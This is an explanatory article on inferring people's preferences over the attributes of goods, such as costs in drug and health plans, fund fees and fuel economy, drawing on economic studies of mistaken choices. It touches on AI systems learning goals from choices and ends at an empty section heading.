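# Inferring human preferences over underlying attributes rather than observed choices

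## Goods, attributes and what counts as a mistake

People want most things for what those things provide, such as a painkiller for relief or an insurance policy for cover at an affordable price. The simplest way to infer preferences from choices is to assume that a person likes the chosen thing itself. An observer who knows what each option provides can also check whether the choice served the person's own ends, and correct the inferred preference if it did not. Economists developed this approach in consumer theory in the 1960s and later in behavioural economics, which studies how real choices depart from textbook rationality. It is now also relevant to people who build AI systems that learn human goals from actions, clicks and ratings.

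Here, a good is any option a person can choose, such as a product, an insurance plan, an action or an answer from an AI system. An attribute is something a good provides that the person may care about.

### Two drug plans

Consider a person choosing a prescription drug plan for next year.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $600 | $400 |
| Expected drug payments | $300 | $700 |
| Total expected cost | $900 | $1,100 |

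The plans are otherwise alike, including in the drugs they cover and how much the payments might vary from year to year. She picks plan B.

Someone who records only goods writes down "prefers B". Someone who looks at attributes sees that the buyer has given up $200 for nothing if she wants a low total cost. The table doesn't state her aim, and she might weigh the two kinds of payment differently. Plan B saves her $200 in premiums and costs her an extra $400 at the pharmacy, so it suits her only if a premium dollar bothers her more than twice as much as a pharmacy dollar. A few people may have reasons to feel that way, such as expecting to have more cash later in the year. Most people value the two equally, and for them plan B is hard to explain as anything but an error. Economists have argued for years over whether older Americans really choose this badly among the drug plans of Medicare,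 the US public health insurance programme.

The costs in the table are expected costs, and the choice should be judged by them. If she stays healthy and spends very little at the pharmacy, plan B may turn out cheaper, but it was still the worse plan to pick in advance.

### What choices reveal

Economists call the entry "prefers B" a revealed preference, meaning a preference that an observer infers from what a person chose when other options were available. Paul Samuelson introduced the theory in 1938 to ground the study of demand in behaviour rather than in satisfaction, which nobody could measure. The theory requires little more than consistency: a person who chooses B when A is available should not choose A on another occasion when B is available. Our buyer can meet this requirement every year and still lose $200 each time.

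Economists need further premises to draw conclusions about welfare from consistent choices. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, lists three: each person is the best judge of her own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern her judgments, and those preferences guide her choices. Under these premises, economists can determine whether she is better off with the salad than with the sandwich by finding out whether she would choose the salad, which is a question of fact. This large advantage explains why the approach has lasted.

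Asking her would give a stated preference, which can in principle be as precise as anyone likes, whereas a handful of choices fits many different preferences. But people are not very good at stating what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an online experiment that compared AI agents working from people's past choices with agents working from their written instructions. On average the choices conveyed preferences better, largely because subjects struggled to put their preferences into words, although results varied a good deal between subjects. Choices therefore carry information about what people want, but that information is hard to interpret.

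### From goods to attributes

Kelvin Lancaster supplied the missing piece. Lancaster (1966), in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, proposed that people seek the characteristics that goods contain and not the goods as such. His model in its simple form, which Lancaster (1975), in *The Theory of Household Behavior*, uses, is a single line:

$$z = Bx$$

Here x lists the quantity of each good, z lists the resulting quantity of each attribute, and the attribute mapping B (unrelated to plan B) is a table showing how much of each attribute one unit of each good provides. In the example, the mapping is the first two rows of the table above. Plan A is x = (1, 0), which gives z = (600, 300), and plan B is x = (0, 1), which gives z = (400, 700). Utility, the number that ranks outcomes from worse to better for this person, is u(z) rather than u(x). For someone who wants a low total cost, u(z) is minus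 the sum of the two payments.

Defining preferences over attributes rather than goods makes it possible to identify wasteful choices. For example, suppose a dollar buys 10 units of protein and 2 of fibre in one breakfast cereal, 2 and 10 in a second, and 5 and 5 in a third. Fifty cents spent on each of the first two buys 6 units of each nutrient. Anyone who wants more of both nutrients but spends the dollar on the third cereal has wasted money, whatever relative weight she puts on protein and fibre. An observer who knows only that she likes the third cereal could not detect this waste. Lancaster makes the general point that efficiency is observable when preferences attach to characteristics, but trivial or unobservable when they attach to goods.

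He also warns that two people in one household may each buy efficiently but, because they want different mixtures, together buy a combination that no efficient individual would. In his illustration, with six goods and two characteristics, the household consumes four goods where a single efficient consumer would need only two. An observer who treats the household as one person will wrongly see its purchases as inefficient.

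Lancaster's consumers have full information and optimise perfectly, so they never misjudge the mapping. Real people choose according to the mapping they believe is true, B′. A person picks the x that maximises u(B′x), so her preference over goods depends on both what she wants and what she thinks the goods will give her. Suppose our buyer thinks drug payments under plan B will come to $400. She expects a total of $800 and picks plan B, as she would with any estimate below $500. If her belief is corrected, her preference over plans reverses, but her preference for a low total cost stays the same.

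Bernheim makes the same distinction between direct judgments, about outcomes people care about for their own sake, and indirect judgments, about the means to those outcomes. In his example, a woman chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, both closed. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas, so her mistake is in her indirect judgment about the boxes, not her direct judgment about fruit.

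Someone who knows a person's false belief can sometimes infer the person's preferences from the mistaken choices it causes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, imagine a person who has just seen a fair coin land heads three times. Offered two bets on the next flip, the person chooses $85 on heads and $120 on tails over $120 on heads and $90 on tails. That is a bad choice for anyone who does not care which side comes up, because both bets pay $120 on one side and the chosen bet pays $5 less on the other. After three tails, the person leans towards heads instead. The pattern points to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that the other side is "due". When the prizes are fruit, the same person, after three heads, prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Somebody who expects tails is giving up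 a piece of fruit to get oranges, so this person likes oranges better, even though the choice was a poor one (before seeing any flips, the person prefers the five-fruit bets).

### Mistakes, and three ways to make one

A definition can now be exact. A person who picks x makes a mistake when some other available option x* would have given her more by her own lights:

$$u(Bx^{*}) > u(Bx)$$

The utility function is her own, the mapping is the true one, and x* must be an option that was available to her. When outcomes are uncertain, both sides are expected values. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) uses a very similar idea when it describes actions that people would not take if they could fully assess the consequences.

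Bernheim warns that definitions of this sort can be circular, because analysts identify mistakes by looking for conflicts with true preferences, and identify true preferences by looking at choices without mistakes. Using attributes makes the definition less circular, because anyone can check the attributes in the inequality without observing a choice, for example by reading the premium in a brochure. But the inequality also depends on u, and people disagree about who has the authority to supply it.

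Our buyer could have ended up with plan B in several ways. In the case above, she falsely believes that the drug payments come to $400. She may instead have been inattentive, reading only the premium, which was in large type, and forming no view about drug payments. Or she may know every figure and miscalculate. Suppose the brochure gives drug payments by the quarter, $75 under plan A and $175 under plan B. She compares the $100 difference with the $200 she saves in premiums over the year, forgetting to multiply by four. A leaflet with the right annual figures would correct the false belief, but it wouldn't help an inattentive buyer who didn't read it.

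Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, point out that apparent mistakes may reflect a sensible trade between the effort of finding out and the benefit of knowing, and they devise a test for which patterns of error fit that account. If comparing plans would have taken our buyer an evening, and she would pay $250 to avoid that, she was right not to compare them. Plan B is still the worse plan, and the definition above still counts it as a mistake, because it ranks only the plans and leaves out the effort of comparing them. Some would include that effort. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and Mistakes*, note that a model's term for such effort may represent a loss people actually bear or may only make the model fit, and that the best policy depends on which is true.

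There is fairly direct evidence that people make mistakes by their own standards. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid subjects to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose among lotteries. Subjects whose choices broke the rules got a chance to reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the rules. They changed their minds because they saw the conflict, so their original choices look more like miscalculation or inattention than the result of a false belief about the lotteries.

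An unusual taste is none of these things. If our buyer minds premiums more than twice as much as pharmacy bills, her u differs from the one the observer assumed, and plan B is the right plan for her. She could study the table above and still pick B. Bernheim maintains that an analyst who weighs the dimensions of life differently may disagree with her, but has no objective ground for overruling her. The same principle applies to some troubling cases. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) quotes Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little opportunity and little hope may reconcile themselves more easily to deprivation. If hardship has lowered what someone wants, her choices can still match her wants perfectly, and they are then not mistakes under the definition.

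Lapses of self-control are hard to classify as either mistakes or preferences. Brookings' *Behavioral Public Choice* sets out a classification by William Congdon, Jeffrey Kling and Sendhil Mullainathan that puts self-control in its own category, between imperfect optimisation and nonstandard preferences. A smoker who knows exactly what cigarettes do has no false belief to correct. Whether lighting one is a mistake depends on which ranking counts as hers, the one she holds while calm or the one she holds while craving, but the definition of a mistake assumes that she has only one ranking.

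### Weights from noisy choices

Real data come from many people, who do not all choose alike even when they face the same menu. To extract attribute weights from such data, researchers need a choice model, an assumption about how preferences and beliefs produce choices. The standard one is the logit:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\mu V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mu V_j}}, \qquad V_i = \sum_k \beta_k z_{ik}$$

P(i) is the probability of choosing option i, z with subscripts i and k is the amount of attribute k that option i provides, and each β is an attribute weight, meaning how much one more unit of that attribute raises the option's value. The scale μ governs how reliably people take the option with the higher V. One way to derive the formula, used in Heckman's *Probabilistic Choice Models* (2023), is to add a random shock to each option's V and assume the person takes the option with the highest total. If the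 shocks are independent draws from the Extreme Value Type I distribution, which is bell-like, the result is exactly the logit formula.

If μ is 1 and each $100 of total cost lowers V by 1, then V is −9 for plan A and −11 for plan B, and the probability of picking B is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. So under the model, roughly one person in eight takes the more expensive plan even when everybody wants a low total cost and knows the figures. The formula is the same whether the shock stands for something these people like about plan B that nobody recorded, in which case they chose well, or for a mistake, in which case each of them lost $200.

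It also makes the odds between two options depend only on those two, so adding an exact copy of plan B under another name lowers plan A's share from 88% to 79%, even though the copy gives nobody a new alternative.

Researchers mostly run the calculation in reverse, from shares to weights. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 60% of buyers choosing between plans A and B take B. Suppose also that, on a second menu where both plans cost $1,000 in total, 80% take the plan with $400 in premiums and $600 in drug payments over the one with $600 in premiums and $400 in drug payments. Let p be the harm done by $100 of premium and d the harm done by $100 of drug payments. The logarithm of the odds equals the difference in V, so the first menu gives 2p − 4d = 0.41 and the second gives 2p − 2d = 1.39. Therefore p ≈ 1.18 and d ≈ 0.49. These buyers act as though a dollar of premium hurts about 2.4 times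 as much as a dollar of drug payments, whereas the ratio should be 1 for people who only want to spend less.

We can trust the ratio more than either number because dividing one weight by another cancels μ. Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model* that data can identify only the products of μ and the weights, so 1.18 alone might mean either that buyers strongly dislike premiums or that they choose very consistently.

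False beliefs also distort the estimated weights. Suppose every buyer wants a low total cost, still with a weight of 1 per $100, but believes that plan B's drug payments will be $400. The share taking B rises from 12% to 73%, and the average buyer spends about $122 more than she would have with the right figure. An economist who enters the true $700 and fits a single weight on total cost will conclude that buyers enjoy spending money, because $100 of extra cost appears to raise V by half a unit. *Welfare calculations in discrete choice models when anticipated and experienced attributes differ* (Train, 2015) shows how to calculate the loss in such cases, for instance when assessing damages for false advertising. The calculation requires data on both what people anticipated and what they got, and records of choices usually contain neither.

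### Attributes and features

So far the observer has known which attributes matter. An algorithm has only its features, the quantities someone chose to record about each option. These may not match the attributes, which are the properties the person cares about.

Suppose an insurance website records only premiums and purchases. A simple theory, that our buyer likes low premiums, then fits her choice of plan B perfectly. Next year the site puts a plan with $200 in premiums and $1,200 in expected drug payments at the top of her list. She may well buy it, as the site predicted, at a total cost of $1,400. Because the site doesn't record drug payments, it would have led her from one mistake to a larger one, and it would treat her purchase as more evidence that she likes low premiums.

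More logging would help in this case, since drug payments are easy to compute from a list of prescriptions. Many attributes are harder to measure, and the algorithm has to use a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the attribute. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* regards the satisfaction of revealed preferences as at best a very weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy.

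Features can also predict choices without being attributes. A plan's position on the page may predict choices very well, though hardly anybody values the position itself. An example from Bernheim shows how hard it can be to tell attributes from other predictors. In it, people pick the option with the highest score on one quantity from among those that clear a threshold on another. One economist takes the first quantity to be salience (how strongly an option catches the eye) and the second to be utility, so that people choose the most noticeable option that is good enough. Another swaps the labels, so that people choose the best of the options they notice. The two economists predict the same choices but disagree about which ones were good. Asking people how satisfied they are might settle the disagreement, but Bernheim doubts it, because attractive options tend to be noticeable and satisfaction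 would probably rise with both quantities.

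## Tests that reveal a mistaken choice

Someone who always picks the worst option can still pass a test of consistency. Suppose an employee chooses among three insurance plans that differ only in total cost: C costs $1,300, D costs $1,100 and E costs $900. He picks C over D, D over E, and C over E, and he picks C when offered all three. These four choices fit the ranking C, D, E, so they pass any test of consistency. But if he wants to spend less, all four are mistakes. A colleague who always picked the cheapest plan would do equally well on the same tests, because reversing a consistent ranking leaves it consistent.

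Calling them mistakes requires an assumption about what he wants. Here we need only the very weak assumption that he would rather keep $200 than lose it. Stronger assumptions let an observer detect more mistakes, but they also make it more plausible that the person wanted something else and made no mistake.

### Dominance

One option dominates another if it is better on at least one attribute and worse on none. Choosing the dominated option is a mistake if the list of attributes is complete and the observer knows whether the person prefers more or less of each. The observer doesn't need to know the attribute weights, because no positive weights could rank the dominated option higher.

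Neither of the two drug plans described earlier dominates the other on the figures as listed, since plan B has the lower premium and plan A the lower drug payments. Health plans usually look like this on paper too. An employee pays a higher premium to get a lower deductible, which is the amount she must spend on care each year before the insurer starts to pay. But she probably cares less about either figure than about how much money she will have left, and on that attribute one plan can dominate. Take two invented plans that use the same doctors and cover everything above the deductible:

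| Medical bills in the year | Low deductible ($2,000 premium, $500 deductible) | High deductible ($1,300 premium, $1,000 deductible) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $1,300 |
| $500 | $2,500 | $1,800 |
| $1,000 or more | $2,500 | $2,300 |

The low-deductible plan costs the employee at least $200 more whatever happens, so it gives her no financial protection. Neither her forecast of her own health nor her dislike of risk can therefore justify choosing it.

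In *Choose to Lose*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) studied 23,894 employees of a US firm who faced a menu much like this one. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how they split medical costs between employee and insurer, and high-deductible plans dominated nearly all the others. Most employees chose dominated plans, and the excess cost came to 24% of the premiums on those plans. Low-income employees were more likely to choose dominated plans.

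If the choice wasn't a mistake, it must reflect some attribute missing from the table, most plausibly timing. If our employee falls ill in January, she pays an extra $500 at once under the high-deductible plan, whereas the low-deductible plan spreads its extra $700 over twelve months of premiums. That could matter to someone with no savings. But she could put the $500 on a credit card at 25% interest, pay it off over the year for about $570 in total, and still spend less than $700. She might also dislike having to think about money whenever she sees a doctor. Bhargava and colleagues examined explanations of this kind using hypothetical choices, and concluded that people picked dominated plans mainly because they didn't understand health insurance, not because they had an informed preference for low deductibles or because the menu was too long.

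Menus like this are common. In *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor examined a survey of US firms that offered both a high-deductible and a lower-deductible plan. In 65% of the firms, the high-deductible plan had the lower maximum possible spending for the year. That plan could still cost more for someone with moderate bills, so a lower maximum doesn't establish dominance, but they estimate that the high-deductible plan did dominate at roughly half the firms.

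Dominance is harder to establish when one option ties up money. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) uses records from a large public university to study two apparent wastes of money, choosing a dominated health plan and saving too little for retirement to collect the employer's full matching contribution. A worker who misses the full match would be giving up free money if she could withdraw the savings at once without penalty, but if she can't touch them for thirty years and has rent to pay this month, she is giving up the match for something she needs.

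### The same thing at two prices

If two options provide the same things at different prices, buying the more expensive one is a mistake. This is a case of dominance in which only price differs, so an observer can identify the mistake without knowing how people value the other attributes. The test applies, for instance, to a branded painkiller and a cheaper one with the same active ingredient. The hard part is confirming that the two options really are the same.

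An index fund buys the shares in a published list, so all funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, hold practically the same portfolio, but their fees vary widely. In *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010) had subjects divide $10,000 among four such funds and rewarded them according to how their portfolios later performed. First-year fees ranged from $309 to $589, as the radio programme Marketplace (2007) reported. Investing the full amount in the most expensive fund therefore cost $280 more in the first year than investing it in the cheapest, however the stock market performed.

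The subjects were Harvard staff, college students and Wharton MBA students, and both groups of students reported admission test scores around the top 2% nationally. Fewer than one in ten subjects put everything in the cheapest fund. On average they paid about as much in fees as they would have by choosing at random, and some groups paid much more.

Outside a laboratory, investors may choose a fund with higher fees because the company also provides advice or a better telephone service. The experimenters ruled this out by giving subjects no access to any such service. To test whether the fees were too much trouble to find in a long prospectus, they gave some subjects a single page with the fees in large, bold numbers. These subjects moved towards the cheaper funds, but according to an early version of *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, more than 80% still did not put all their money in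 the cheapest one. Spreading risk does not explain this either, because four funds that hold the same shares rise and fall together.

Subjects relied instead on each fund's average annual return since it opened. Two identical funds can differ on this figure because one opened just before a boom and the other just before a crash. When the experimenters made these returns prominent, subjects moved money towards the funds with the higher figures. They reasonably wanted a high future return, but had a false belief about which fund would provide it.

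Low stakes may explain why subjects didn't compare the prospectuses carefully, since the experimenters paid only some of them, chosen at random, but finding the smallest of four numbers on a page takes only seconds. Choi and colleagues also found that subjects with more financial knowledge paid lower fees, and that those who chose expensive funds sensed they were making a mistake. People who actually preferred expensive funds would have no reason to feel that way.

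### A dollar now and a dollar later

Most choices involve neither a dominated option nor a pair of identical ones. For example, a car that burns less fuel often costs more to buy, and whether it is worth the extra depends on how the buyer weighs purchase price against fuel cost. Because both costs are money, an observer can assume that a dollar of purchase price should count as much as a dollar of future fuel cost, after discounting the future dollar for the interest the buyer earns or saves by paying later. Economists have made the same assumption about premiums and pharmacy bills in Medicare drug plans.

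For a car, the present value of fuel costs is:

$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{s_t \, m_t \, g_t}{e\,(1+r)^t}$$

Here m is the number of miles driven in year t, g the expected price of a gallon of gasoline, e the car's fuel economy in miles per gallon, s the probability that the car is still on the road, and r the annual discount rate. If a buyer will pay γ dollars more for a car whose F is one dollar lower, the test is whether γ equals 1.

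Two cars are alike except that one gets 25 miles per gallon and the other 30. A buyer drives 12,000 miles a year, expects gasoline to stay at $3.50 a gallon, and will keep the car for ten years before scrapping it. The first car uses 480 gallons a year and the second 400, so the second saves her $280 a year. At a discount rate of 4%, those savings are worth $2,271 today. If she refuses to pay even $1,500 more for the efficient car, she appears to be neglecting fuel costs.

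She may have a good reason, though. If she would have to borrow the extra money at 15%, the savings are worth only $1,405 and she is right to refuse. If she drives 6,000 miles a year, they are worth $1,136 even at 4%. A researcher who knows neither her mileage nor her interest rate can't distinguish these cases from neglect. Real cars also differ in power, size and comfort, so an efficient model may sell for a low price because it is less enjoyable to drive.

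Researchers deal with the last problem by following the same car models over time and observing how their prices change when fuel costs change. Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer (2013), in *Are Consumers Myopic?*, used changes in the price of gasoline. If gasoline rises by a dollar a gallon, the difference in annual running costs between the cars in the example grows by $80. If buyers expect the rise to last, the difference in the cars' prices should grow by $649. Busse and colleagues calculated the discount rate that would make the observed price changes correct. Under various assumptions about mileage, how long cars last and how strongly demand responds to price, they got a range of rates similar to the interest rates car buyers pay on loans. They concluded that there was little evidence of myopia, meaning neglect of future costs. By comparison, Jerry Hausman had estimated that buyers of air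 conditioners discount their future energy bills at 25% a year.

Allcott and Wozny (2014), in *Gasoline Prices, Fuel Economy, and the Energy Paradox*, also used gasoline prices, with data on 86 million transactions at dealerships and auctions between 1999 and 2008. They found that car prices moved as if buyers would pay only 76 cents more up front to avoid a dollar of discounted fuel cost. This result is closer to that of Busse and colleagues than it seems. In the example, a buyer who values the savings at 76 cents on the dollar will pay $1,726 extra for the efficient car, as would an unbiased buyer who discounted at just under 10%. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether 10% is a reasonable rate for her, and it might be for many people with car loans.

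The estimates also depend on what buyers expect gasoline to cost in future. If they expect a one-dollar rise to last only two years, the price difference in the example should grow by $151, rather than the $649 implied by a permanent rise. A researcher who wrongly assumed a permanent rise would call an observed change of $400 too small, when it is far too large. Allcott and Wozny report that different forecasts affect their result, and that vehicle markets take up to six months to respond to a change in gasoline prices. The delay suggests that some buyers used out-of-date figures, which they could do even if they cared about fuel costs as much as anyone else.

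*Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* (Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem, 2021) avoids relying on changes in gasoline prices by studying an abrupt correction that Hyundai and Kia had to make to their fuel economy ratings. The carmakers had overstated the ratings of several models by one to six miles per gallon, and the correction affected about 1.6 million vehicles. The cars did not change, so any fall in their prices should reflect what buyers thought of the new figures. According to a passage quoted in *Consumer Myopia*, by the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2024), the carmakers compensated people who had already bought but not those who bought afterwards. Later buyers therefore bore the full fuel cost.

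Prices of the affected models fell by 1.2%, or just under $300, according to *Car Buyers Seem to Undervalue Fuel Economy*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* estimates that buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents to avoid a dollar of fuel cost, discounted at 4%. At that rate, a buyer in the example would pay between $363 and $886 for savings worth $2,271. An unbiased buyer would pay so little only if she discounted future savings at 29% to 77% a year, and hardly anyone who can get an ordinary car loan has reason to do that.

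Interest rates therefore don't easily explain the third study, but differences in how visible the information is might. Drivers pass gasoline prices on large signs every day, whereas a fuel-economy rating is one of many figures on a window sticker. Buyers may respond fairly well to the first and poorly to the second. Some may have missed the correction, although the national news covered it widely and the carmakers changed the ratings at once on websites and dealer lots. Anyone who missed it would have kept paying the old price because of a false belief about the car, even if she gave fuel costs their full weight. But some buyers probably lost trust in the two companies, which would have pushed prices down further and made people appear to care more about fuel than they did.

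All three studies infer buyers' valuations from market prices, so they can't show which buyers made mistakes. An average of 76 cents might mean that everyone undervalues fuel by a quarter, or that about three quarters of buyers value it correctly and the rest ignore it. The average still matters for policy. Researchers writing for the Cato Institute explain that the usual case for taxing gasoline rather than regulating cars weakens if buyers substantially undervalue fuel economy, because other policies may then correct the error better.

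### Whether any stable preference fits

Each test so far assumes something specific about what people want. *Revealed Preference Analysis of Characteristics Models* (Blow, Browning and Crawford, 2008) assumes much less, and tests whether any stable preference over attributes could have produced a person's whole record of purchases. It uses Lancaster's mapping, z = Bx, in which the attributes of different goods add up. Such a preference exists exactly when two conditions hold.

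The first concerns prices. In each period t it must be possible to give every attribute j an implicit price π, which is what one more unit of it is worth to the buyer in money, such that for every good i with market price p:

$$p_{it} \ge \sum_j B_{ji}\,\pi_{jt}, \quad \text{with equality if she buys good } i$$

Each good she buys costs exactly what its attributes are worth to her, and each good she doesn't buy costs at least as much as its attributes are worth to her. An attribute's implicit price may be negative, since some people would pay to avoid it.

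The second condition connects the periods. There must be a utility level U for each period, and a positive number λ that converts money into utility, such that for every pair of periods s and t:

$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t \sum_j \pi_{jt}\,(z_{js} - z_{jt})$$

This means if she got a better bundle of attributes in period s than in period t, the better bundle must have been more expensive at period t's implicit prices. Otherwise she should have bought it then. A computer can check both conditions in a finite number of steps using linear programming, a standard method for problems whose constraints are all linear. According to the economist Polisson, tests of this type cover all the theory's empirical implications, so learning more from the same purchases would require further assumptions.

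In a 2005 working-paper version, Blow and colleagues applied the test to milk bought by 2,500 Danish households over two years. They divided the milk into six types and described each by three attributes: fat, organic production, and a basic "milkiness" common to all. Conventional milk averaged 5.09 kroner per litre for skimmed (0.1% fat), 5.34 for semi-skimmed (1.5%) and 6.11 for full-fat (3.5%).

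Suppose a household buys a litre of skimmed and a litre of full-fat at these prices. The first condition then fixes the implicit prices at 5.06 kroner for a litre of milkiness and 0.30 for each percentage point of fat, which makes a litre of semi-skimmed worth 5.51. The shop sells it for 5.34, so the condition fails. The household spent 11.20 kroner but could have had the same amounts of milk and fat for 10.91 by buying 1.7 litres of semi-skimmed and 0.3 of full-fat. If it bought the same two cartons at the same prices every month, its choices over goods would be perfectly consistent, but it would waste 0.29 kroner each time.

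The full-fat milk might instead be for a toddler and the skimmed for a parent. Lancaster warned about this problem of treating a household as one person, and the Danish data fit the warning to some extent. Single-person households passed the test more often and those with pre-school children less often, although household characteristics explained very little of the overall pattern.

About 94% of households were consistent over goods, and 76% also passed the test over attributes. But households had recorded prices only for the milk they bought, and this version of the test lets the missing prices take whatever values are most favourable to passing. When the researchers instead used the median price for the region and month, the figures fell to 71% and 60%. About 400 households that had passed the attribute test now failed it, even though their purchases were the same.

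A household can pass and still have chosen badly. If it pays an extra 1.20 kroner a litre for organic milk because it wrongly believes the milk prevents colds, it can satisfy both conditions, and the implicit price of organic production will include the value of the imaginary benefit.

Failing the test doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, either. The household's tastes may have changed during the two years, or the mapping may be wrong. Full-fat milk may have a taste that no mixture of other milks can reproduce. The test also leaves out butter and cheese, which people can eat to get fat.

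There may also be attributes that nobody recorded. Blow and colleagues prove that if a buyer purchases every good in every period, and her choices are consistent over goods, then some set of extra attributes will always make those choices fit a stable preference. With six types of milk and three known attributes, a long enough record of purchases would generally require three more. But then there are as many attributes as goods, and anyone who passes the ordinary test of consistency will also pass the attribute test. If a researcher makes the choices fit by adding an attribute called "quality", it may be something that people value, or it may only be a label for their mistakes.

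## Medicare drug plans: a disputed case

Medicare began to cover prescription drugs in 2006 through Part D. Private insurers design and sell the plans, and a typical older American had more than forty to choose from. The standard plan paid nothing towards the first $250 of a person's drug costs, then most of the cost until spending reached a wide band called the donut hole, where it again paid nothing. Above that band, it paid 95%. Most insurers also sold variations, some of which covered the donut hole for a higher premium.

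In *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, Abaluck and Gruber (2011) examined the plans people chose in that first year. Drug plans suit the attribute approach because people buy them mainly to pay for drugs, and pharmacy records show which drugs each person takes. An observer can therefore estimate what every available plan would have cost each buyer.

### What the other plans would have cost

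The records came from Wolters Kluwer, a company that passes electronic claims from pharmacies to insurers. They listed each person's drugs, payments and insurer, but not which of the insurer's plans the person had. Abaluck and Gruber inferred the plan by comparing what the person paid for each prescription with the insurers' published schedules. Where several plans fitted, they picked one at random, weighted by national enrolment. Their final sample had 477,393 people, with an average age of almost 75.

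The records show only what a person paid under her own plan. To estimate what she would have paid under the others, Abaluck and Gruber built a calculator that applied each plan's rules to her 2006 prescriptions. They assumed that she would have taken the same drugs under any plan, except that she could switch to the cheapest version of a drug with the same name. Someone facing higher charges might have filled fewer prescriptions, but Abaluck and Gruber argue that this would barely affect the results.

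The calculator gives costs in hindsight. To estimate what each buyer could have expected, the researchers also divided people into 1,000 groups by their 2005 drug spending and their use of branded and generic drugs. For each person, they ran the 2006 prescriptions of 200 members of the same group through every plan. The average of the 200 results for a plan is the person's expected drug payment under it, and their variance measures the plan's risk.

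Only 12.2% of people chose the cheapest plan available to them. By switching to it, people could have saved an average of 30.9% of their total spending on premiums and drug payments. These figures are calculated with hindsight, but the choices look even worse when costs are predicted from 2005 records. Caution doesn't explain the choices. Even if people could switch only to plans no riskier than their own, over 70% could have paid less, and the typical saving would have been 23.3%.

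### Three restrictions on the weights

People might have paid more to get something else they wanted, such as better service. To see what their choices responded to, Abaluck and Gruber estimated a logit model in which the value of plan j to person i is:

$$u_{ij} = \beta_0\pi_j + \beta_1\mu^{*}_{ij} + \beta_2\sigma^2_{ij} + x_j\lambda + q_{b(j)}\delta + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here π is the premium, μ* the expected drug payment and σ² the variance of that payment. The list x contains financial features printed in the brochure, such as the deductible and donut-hole coverage, which are the same for every buyer. The quality of the company's brand b is q, which includes customer ratings published by Medicare. The random shock ε covers everything else that affects the choice. The remaining Greek letters are attribute weights to be estimated from choices.

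Suppose a buyer cares only about how much money she will have left, and dislikes risk to the same degree whatever her wealth. If drug payments follow a bell curve, she should rank plans of equal quality by:

$$\pi_j + \mu^{*}_{ij} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\sigma^2_{ij}$$

A lower total is better, and γ measures her dislike of risk. If γ is 0.0003 per dollar, a value Abaluck and Gruber use in one of their calculations, she would pay about $38 to remove uncertainty with a standard deviation of $500.

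This ranking implies three restrictions on the weights:

- β₀ = β₁. A dollar of premium counts as much as a dollar of expected drug payments.
- λ = 0. A deductible matters only through its effect on what she will probably pay and how uncertain that is, so it should carry no further weight of its own.
- β₂ < 0. She prefers less risk, other things being equal.

Real people don't have exactly these preferences, and drug payments don't follow a bell curve. Abaluck and Gruber therefore simulated buyers with several standard kinds of preference, using the real distribution of costs. Rational simulated buyers sometimes broke the restrictions slightly, but by much less than real buyers did.

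### The estimated weights

In the most demanding version of the basic model, which accounts for each company's popularity in each state, the weight was −0.5218 per $100 of premiums and −0.0967 per $100 of drug payments. People therefore acted as though a dollar in premiums mattered more than five times as much as a dollar at the pharmacy.

Buyers also paid more for features listed in a plan's description than those features were worth to them. They would pay over $300 in premiums for full donut-hole coverage, on top of whatever it saved them in drug payments. That extra amount alone was more than the coverage saved the average person. In a simulation, rational buyers with a strong dislike of risk would pay $9 on top of their savings.

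The estimated weight on risk was close to zero, as if people didn't care about it. Abaluck and Gruber trust this result least, because their measure of risk may include costs the buyer already expected. Someone who has just had a diagnosis knows that her drug bills will rise, even though her 2005 records don't show it. When they allowed for such private knowledge, they found that people seemed to anticipate about 60% of the variation in drug payments that the records couldn't predict. Since this meant buyers faced less uncertainty, the same choices implied a much stronger dislike of risk.

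Private knowledge also affects the comparison between premiums and drug payments. The basic model uses actual 2006 payments, which include surprises nobody could have acted on, so buyers look less responsive to drug costs than they really were. Correcting for this in a smaller sample of 15,000 people reduced the premium weight from about 6.9 times the drug-payment weight to 4.4 times, so surprises explain part of the gap between the two weights, but a large part remains.

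These weights can be applied to the two plans from earlier, plan A with $600 in premiums and $300 in expected drug payments, and plan B with $400 and $700:

$$V_A = -0.5218(6) - 0.0967(3) \approx -3.42$$

$$V_B = -0.5218(4) - 0.0967(7) \approx -2.76$$

The logit formula then gives a probability of about 0.66 that a buyer picks plan B, which costs $200 more. If both weights are −0.5218, the values become −4.70 and −5.74, and she picks plan A with a probability of about 0.74. This illustration ignores all other plan features, so it doesn't predict how real plans with these costs would sell.

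People may still care about their pharmacy bills despite the low weight on drug payments, as in the earlier example of false beliefs. Few people can work out what their own drugs would cost under each of forty plans, whereas the premium is printed in the brochure. Abaluck and Gruber acknowledge that their model can't distinguish people who knowingly use a rule of thumb to save time from people who misjudge the costs.

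### From corrected weights to a 27% loss

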